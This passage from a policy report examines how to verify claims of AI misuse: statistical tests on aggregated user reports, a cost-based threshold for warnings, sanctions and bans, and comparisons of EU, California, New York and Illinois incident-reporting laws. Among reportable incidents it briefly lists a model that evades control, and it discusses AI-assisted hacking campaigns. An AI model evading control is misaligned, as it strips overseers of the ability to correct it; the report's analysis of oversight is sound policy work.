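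Dai and colleagues also derive a minimum for how often harm happens within the group, which depends on the rate of false reports. Suppose a group makes up 1.5 times its expected share of reports, and its harmed members report at twice the population's average rate. If its unharmed members report at the average rate, at least half of the group must have been harmed. If they report at 1.4 times the average rate, the minimum drops to about 17%, and at 1.5 times it is zero. Reports alone don't reveal any of these rates.

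The researchers used 2019 data on US mortgage refusals, where they could check the answer, to test the effect of misleading reports. They simulated refused applicants filing complaints and looked for groups in which financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. When applicants in poor financial health were the most likely to complain, alarms came sooner but identified groups that had suffered less. In one setting, the fastest version of the test raised its first alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it identified had a real risk only 1.05 times the average.

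The basic method also assumes that reports are independent, though Dai and colleagues note that this assumption can be relaxed. A coordinated campaign would break it. In the bank example, a law firm that filed 17 reports in a row for clients over 70 would by itself push the money past $290.

Dai and colleagues exclude catalogues such as the AI Incident Database, which collect separate events involving many systems. Nobody knows how many people could have appeared in such a catalogue, so there is no expected share to compare with. The method would suit a bank or a voice-cloning company that takes reports from its own customers, but outsiders would have to trust its figures for who those customers are.

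A formal test may be unnecessary for a first look at the data. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) contrasts statistical guarantees with looser approaches, such as grouping similar reports with software and reading the results. A cluster of 20 reports describing the same fake lawyer would be a good reason to call the police, even though nobody could calculate the probability of a coincidence.

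## Matching the standard of evidence to the policy decision

A claim graded as unresolved in a database may still justify a warning, but it would be a poor reason to punish someone. How sure a policymaker needs to be depends on how much damage would result from acting on a false claim and from ignoring a true one.

### The decision threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true, $F$ the cost of acting on it if it is false, and $M$ the cost of ignoring it if it is true. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pM$. Acting is the better choice when

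$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If $F$ is 1 and $M$ is 9, the threshold is 10%. If $F$ is 6 and $M$ is 4, it is 60%. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be in any unit. The costs in this table are invented:

| Decision | Main claim it depends on | $F$ | $M$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn possible victims | Someone is attacking in this way | 1 | 9 | 10% |
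| Open an inquiry | There may be something to find | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Make companies report | Such harm happens and outsiders can't see it | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Impose sanctions | This party did it | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Ban a model | The model gives attackers uplift they couldn't get elsewhere | 8 | 2 | 80% |

The five decisions depend on different claims, as well as requiring different strengths of evidence. Good evidence that hackers attacked hotel Wi-Fi justifies warning hotels, but does little to justify banning the AI model they used. The wording of a decision also affects which claims must be true. Microsoft and ReliaQuest saw similarities to two different Russian groups. A sanction on Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service would be justified only if the attribution to Midnight Blizzard is right, while a sanction on the Russian state would be justified if either group was responsible, which is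 more probable.

$M$ should include only the harm that the measure would prevent. For instance, a ban on a company's hosted model prevents little harm if hackers can do almost as well with a downloadable one.

The threshold for each type of decision varies with $M$. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, $M$ might be 72 rather than 2, and the threshold for a ban would fall from 80% to 10%. With a large enough $M$, however, the formula justifies acting on almost any claim, and the people who estimate $M$ are often the interested parties who made the claim. An editor or analyst should check these parties' estimate of the damage as carefully as their account of the event.

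Legal standards of proof also reflect which mistake lawmakers consider worse. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects certain employees of AI companies from retaliation if they report dangers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an employee who sues has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. This 50% threshold treats mistakes in either direction as equally bad. The company must then produce "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee anyway, a higher standard that favours the employee. Standards of proof also protect people from punishment on weak evidence, even if weighing the harms of each mistake would favour punishing them.

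### Reversibility and waiting for a check

A measure the government can undo does less harm if the claim is false. If a sanction lasts only a month while investigators check the claim, $F$ might fall from 6 to 1. But a temporary measure also prevents less harm, so $M$ might fall from 4 to 2. Together, these changes would lower the threshold from 60% to 33%.

Some measures are harder to undo than they look. For example, some security companies still treated MeetingTV's domain as risky months after Koi Security corrected its report. Officials who call a measure temporary should therefore decide in advance who will lift it and how to tell everyone who acted on it.

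Waiting for better evidence is useful only if the evidence could change the decision. In the earlier example of malware that a gang may have written with AI, a security company's report brought the probability to 43%. An outside laboratory's findings could then raise it to 92% or lower it to 14%. If the threshold for a warning is 10%, the government has no reason to wait, because both results are above it. If the threshold for a sanction is 60%, the government should wait, because 43% is too low and the laboratory's findings could raise it above 60%.

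The hardest case is in between. Suppose a regulator could order an AI company to suspend the coding feature that the gang allegedly used, with $F = 3$ and $M = 7$. The threshold is 30%, so the current evidence is sufficient, but a negative result would make it insufficient. If $d$ is the part of the harm that would happen before the laboratory finished, the expected costs are

$$\text{act now: } 0.571 \times 3 = 1.71$$

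$$\text{wait: } \underbrace{0.571 \times 0.05 \times 3}_{\text{false finding}} + \underbrace{0.429 \times 0.2 \times 7}_{\text{missed prompts}} + \underbrace{0.429 \times 0.8 \times d}_{\text{harm during the wait}} = 0.69 + 0.34d.$$

Waiting is better if $d$ is less than 3. The regulator should therefore wait if the laboratory needs a week and the harm would build up over a year, but not if most of the harm would happen within days.

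### The dispute over demanding strong evidence

People who want governments to act early fear that harm will grow while officials wait for proof. If the damage from some kind of misuse doubles every six months, it will be four times as high after a year's delay. For the worst harms, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, conclusive evidence might arrive only with the attack. California's legislature accepted an argument of this kind. The findings at the start of SB 53 refer to "concern" that advanced systems could have dangerous capabilities, not to a past catastrophe.

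Demanding strong evidence can also reward secrecy. Often only the AI company can establish what its model did. If the government won't act without proof and can't make the company provide any, the company can prevent regulation by publishing nothing.

The opposite fear is that governments will base rules on marketing. For example, a law based on the paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware attacks could have stayed in force long after critics discredited the paper. Companies can also use alarming evidence to get rules that suit them. Large companies can afford a licensing system that would ruin a small competitor, and Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of wanting something close to this.

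SB 53 partly addresses this worry because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But weak rules can also benefit companies. New York's original law allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version lowered these to $1 million and $3 million. The change doesn't show who asked for it, but someone worried about industry influence should look at what lawmakers removed as well as what they added.

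Those who fear delay mostly argue that $M$ is large and growing, while those who fear manipulation mostly argue that $p$ is lower than it looks and $F$ is higher. They can both be right, because a large $M$ lowers the threshold but doesn't make a vendor's report more likely to be true.

The fear of manipulation is a much better argument against bans and sanctions than against measures that produce evidence. A company may profit from a ban on its competitor's model, but it is hard to see how it would profit from having to show an investigator its own logs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislature cited when it passed SB 53, argues that incident reporting is a comparatively small burden because companies have to report only when something goes wrong. It also suggests requiring more documentation for more serious incidents. A reporting duty is therefore a reasonable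 response when the evidence is too weak to justify stronger measures, provided that someone can check the reports.

### Laws that require AI companies to report

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that give authorities some evidence beyond what AI companies choose to publish. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes California, New York and Illinois as using the same template. The table covers New York's RAISE Act as it will apply from 1 January 2027.

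| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does misuse by outsiders count? | Probably, if it leads to a "serious incident" | Only at catastrophic scale | Only at catastrophic scale | Only at catastrophic scale |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" for the largest general-purpose models; usually 15 days for high-risk systems | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
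| Who checks? | The EU's AI Office or national authorities can investigate | The Office of Emergency Services must review reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services must review reports | The state emergency agency and attorney general must review reports |
| What does the public see? | No duty to publish | Reports are secret; yearly anonymised summary for lawmakers from 2027 | Reports are secret; yearly anonymised summary for lawmakers from 2028 | Reports are secret; yearly anonymised summary for lawmakers by 2029; audit reports with redactions |

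All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The states' definition of a reportable incident excludes nearly all the misuse that incident databases record. Misuse generally counts only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts separately, but only if someone is hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, mentions an AI-assisted financial scam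 that cost $25.6 million. To be reportable, the loss would have needed to be about 39 times as large, even if nobody had supervised the AI.

The GTG-1002 campaign would almost certainly not have qualified either. Anthropic reported no deaths and no damage on that scale. People also made several important decisions in each hacking campaign, which may have been enough oversight to exclude GTG-1002 from the definition regardless of how much damage it did.

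A developer also has to judge uplift before it knows whether the law applies, so an interested party makes the initial judgement. The laws exclude risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). They also exclude harm to which the developer's model did not "materially contribute". A developer can use the first exclusion if the information is in a textbook, but not if it is otherwise available only from a downloadable model.

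The event that starts the reporting period also matters. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer either decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has, so a company can't delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion. Both states let companies amend their reports later, so companies can meet the early deadline without guessing at the cause.

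The EU law is broader in some ways. Mengesha and colleagues explain that Article 73 covers AI systems the law classes as high-risk, while Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Under the Act's definition, an incident can lead to harm "directly or indirectly" and need not involve a malfunction, so misuse probably counts. But the harm must be one the Act lists, such as death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Mengesha and colleagues object that this list leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. Reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine them.

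An amendment has delayed the EU's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Those powers could help it check a company's account of an incident.

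### What the Illinois audits will cover

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. An earlier version of California's bill would have required them from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

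The audit covers Section 10 of the Illinois law, which concerns the company's published safety plan, but not Section 15, which requires the company to report incidents. An auditor must check whether the company has followed its own procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, but doesn't have to check whether it reported every incident or described each one accurately. The law does require audits of incident reporting in any federal rules that would replace it. Illinois could improve its own audits by adding the same requirement.

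Section 10's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still help in checking claims about misuse. An auditor who tests compliance with the whole section would have to consider whether the company had made any such statements.

### The drug regulator's powers

The FDA can do more to check a company's reports than American states can. A drug manufacturer has 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and missing from the drug's label, even if the manufacturer doubts that its drug was responsible. An AI developer, by contrast, first has to decide whether its model materially contributed to the harm.

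FDA inspectors can visit a drug manufacturer and compare its complaint files with the reports it submitted. If the company failed to keep records or make reports, the agency can seek a court order or withdraw approval for the drug, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. SB 53 requires state officials to "review" reports but gives them no new power to inspect the underlying logs. Its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies it applies to, a weaker threat than losing the right to sell a product.

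New York may end up with stronger checks. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the state's office add requirements for companies to report or publish information after an incident. The office could require a timeline, relevant logs and a list of the claims the company hasn't been able to verify.

Even the FDA's powers mostly help it establish whether a company passed on what it knew, not whether the drug caused the reaction. AI regulators would have the same difficulty establishing causation, and for misuse they would also need evidence from victims.

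### Proposals for better reporting systems

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, medicine and nuclear power. They distinguish between systems that help people learn from mistakes and systems that hold companies accountable. One system cannot easily do both, because people are less willing to describe their mistakes to someone who may fine them.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System gives pilots some immunity and sends their reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes identifying details. The system has received more than two million reports. But when the railroad regulator set up a similar system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI companies compete fiercely and share little about their models, so a voluntary system for them could also attract few participants. Wei and Heim add that the close relationship between regulator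 and industry that helped in aviation could raise concerns about industry influence in AI.

There is some evidence that compulsory reporting reduces harm. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Companies may have improved their security to avoid reporting. But complaints are a form of spontaneous reporting, so some of the fall could reflect a change in who complained.

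The same study shows why definitions matter. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the decryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" could create a similar loophole in AI laws, since a company could cite a single human approval as a reason not to report an attack.

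A lower threshold for misuse would capture more incidents, but one set too low would bury officials in reports they can't use, as happened with Amazon's reports to NCMEC. One solution would be to require AI companies to report each confirmed break-in or large fraud separately, and to give only yearly totals for attempts they blocked. Companies could report smaller cases voluntarily to an agency that can't fine them.

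The contents of a report matter as much as the number of reports. The three states ask for little more than the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and the reasons it qualifies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a form that also covers the model's name and version, how people were using it, how autonomously it was working, what tools it could access, and what safeguards it had. Those details would make it easier to judge what part AI played.

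A report form can't replace the underlying records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an AI agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. Wei and Heim warn that companies that expect their reports to be used against them in court may keep fewer records. A law that requires reports should therefore also require companies to preserve the evidence for a fixed period.

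CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an investigative safety board for significant AI incidents. The US already has one for transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates but has no power to regulate. A similar board for AI could carry out the confidential inspections described earlier, and companies might cooperate more readily if it couldn't fine them. To investigate misuse, the board would need to work with the police, because the people responsible are usually outside the company and may still be attacking.

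### Why compulsory reports still need checking

A company that has to report an incident still has reasons to describe it favourably. The three states ban developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. They can fine large developers that break the rule.

Such a penalty makes lies less likely but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. In the malware example, the security company had a 0.3 chance of reporting a false claim. Suppose a third of that chance came from deliberate exaggeration, and the penalty stopped all of it. The chance would fall to 0.2, and the report would raise the probability that the claim is true to 53% instead of 43%. The gain would be larger if the penalty also made the company check its findings more carefully. A penalty that made the company afraid to report true findings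 would undo some of this benefit.

The states' bans wouldn't apply to this security company because they cover only developers of the largest AI models. They also cover only statements about catastrophic risk and safety plans, so Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in GTG-1002 probably falls outside them. The good-faith exception would protect an honest error such as Anthropic's original figure for the rate of requests.

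A reporting duty also makes a company's silence stronger evidence that it had no incident. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has had a reportable incident. If companies voluntarily report 30% of such incidents, hearing nothing lowers the probability only to 15%. If a legal duty raises that share to 90%, hearing nothing lowers it to about 2%. But individual reports are secret in all three states, so only officials can draw this conclusion. An outside researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether there was no incident or the company reported one confidentially.

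Employees may be the best check on whether companies comply. The California and Illinois laws protect staff who work on these risks when they have reasonable cause to report their employer to the authorities for breaking the law. An engineer who has seen the logs can contradict a misleading report or reveal that one is missing. Employees may also have interests of their own, such as a grievance against a manager, so investigators should use their disclosures to decide which records to request.
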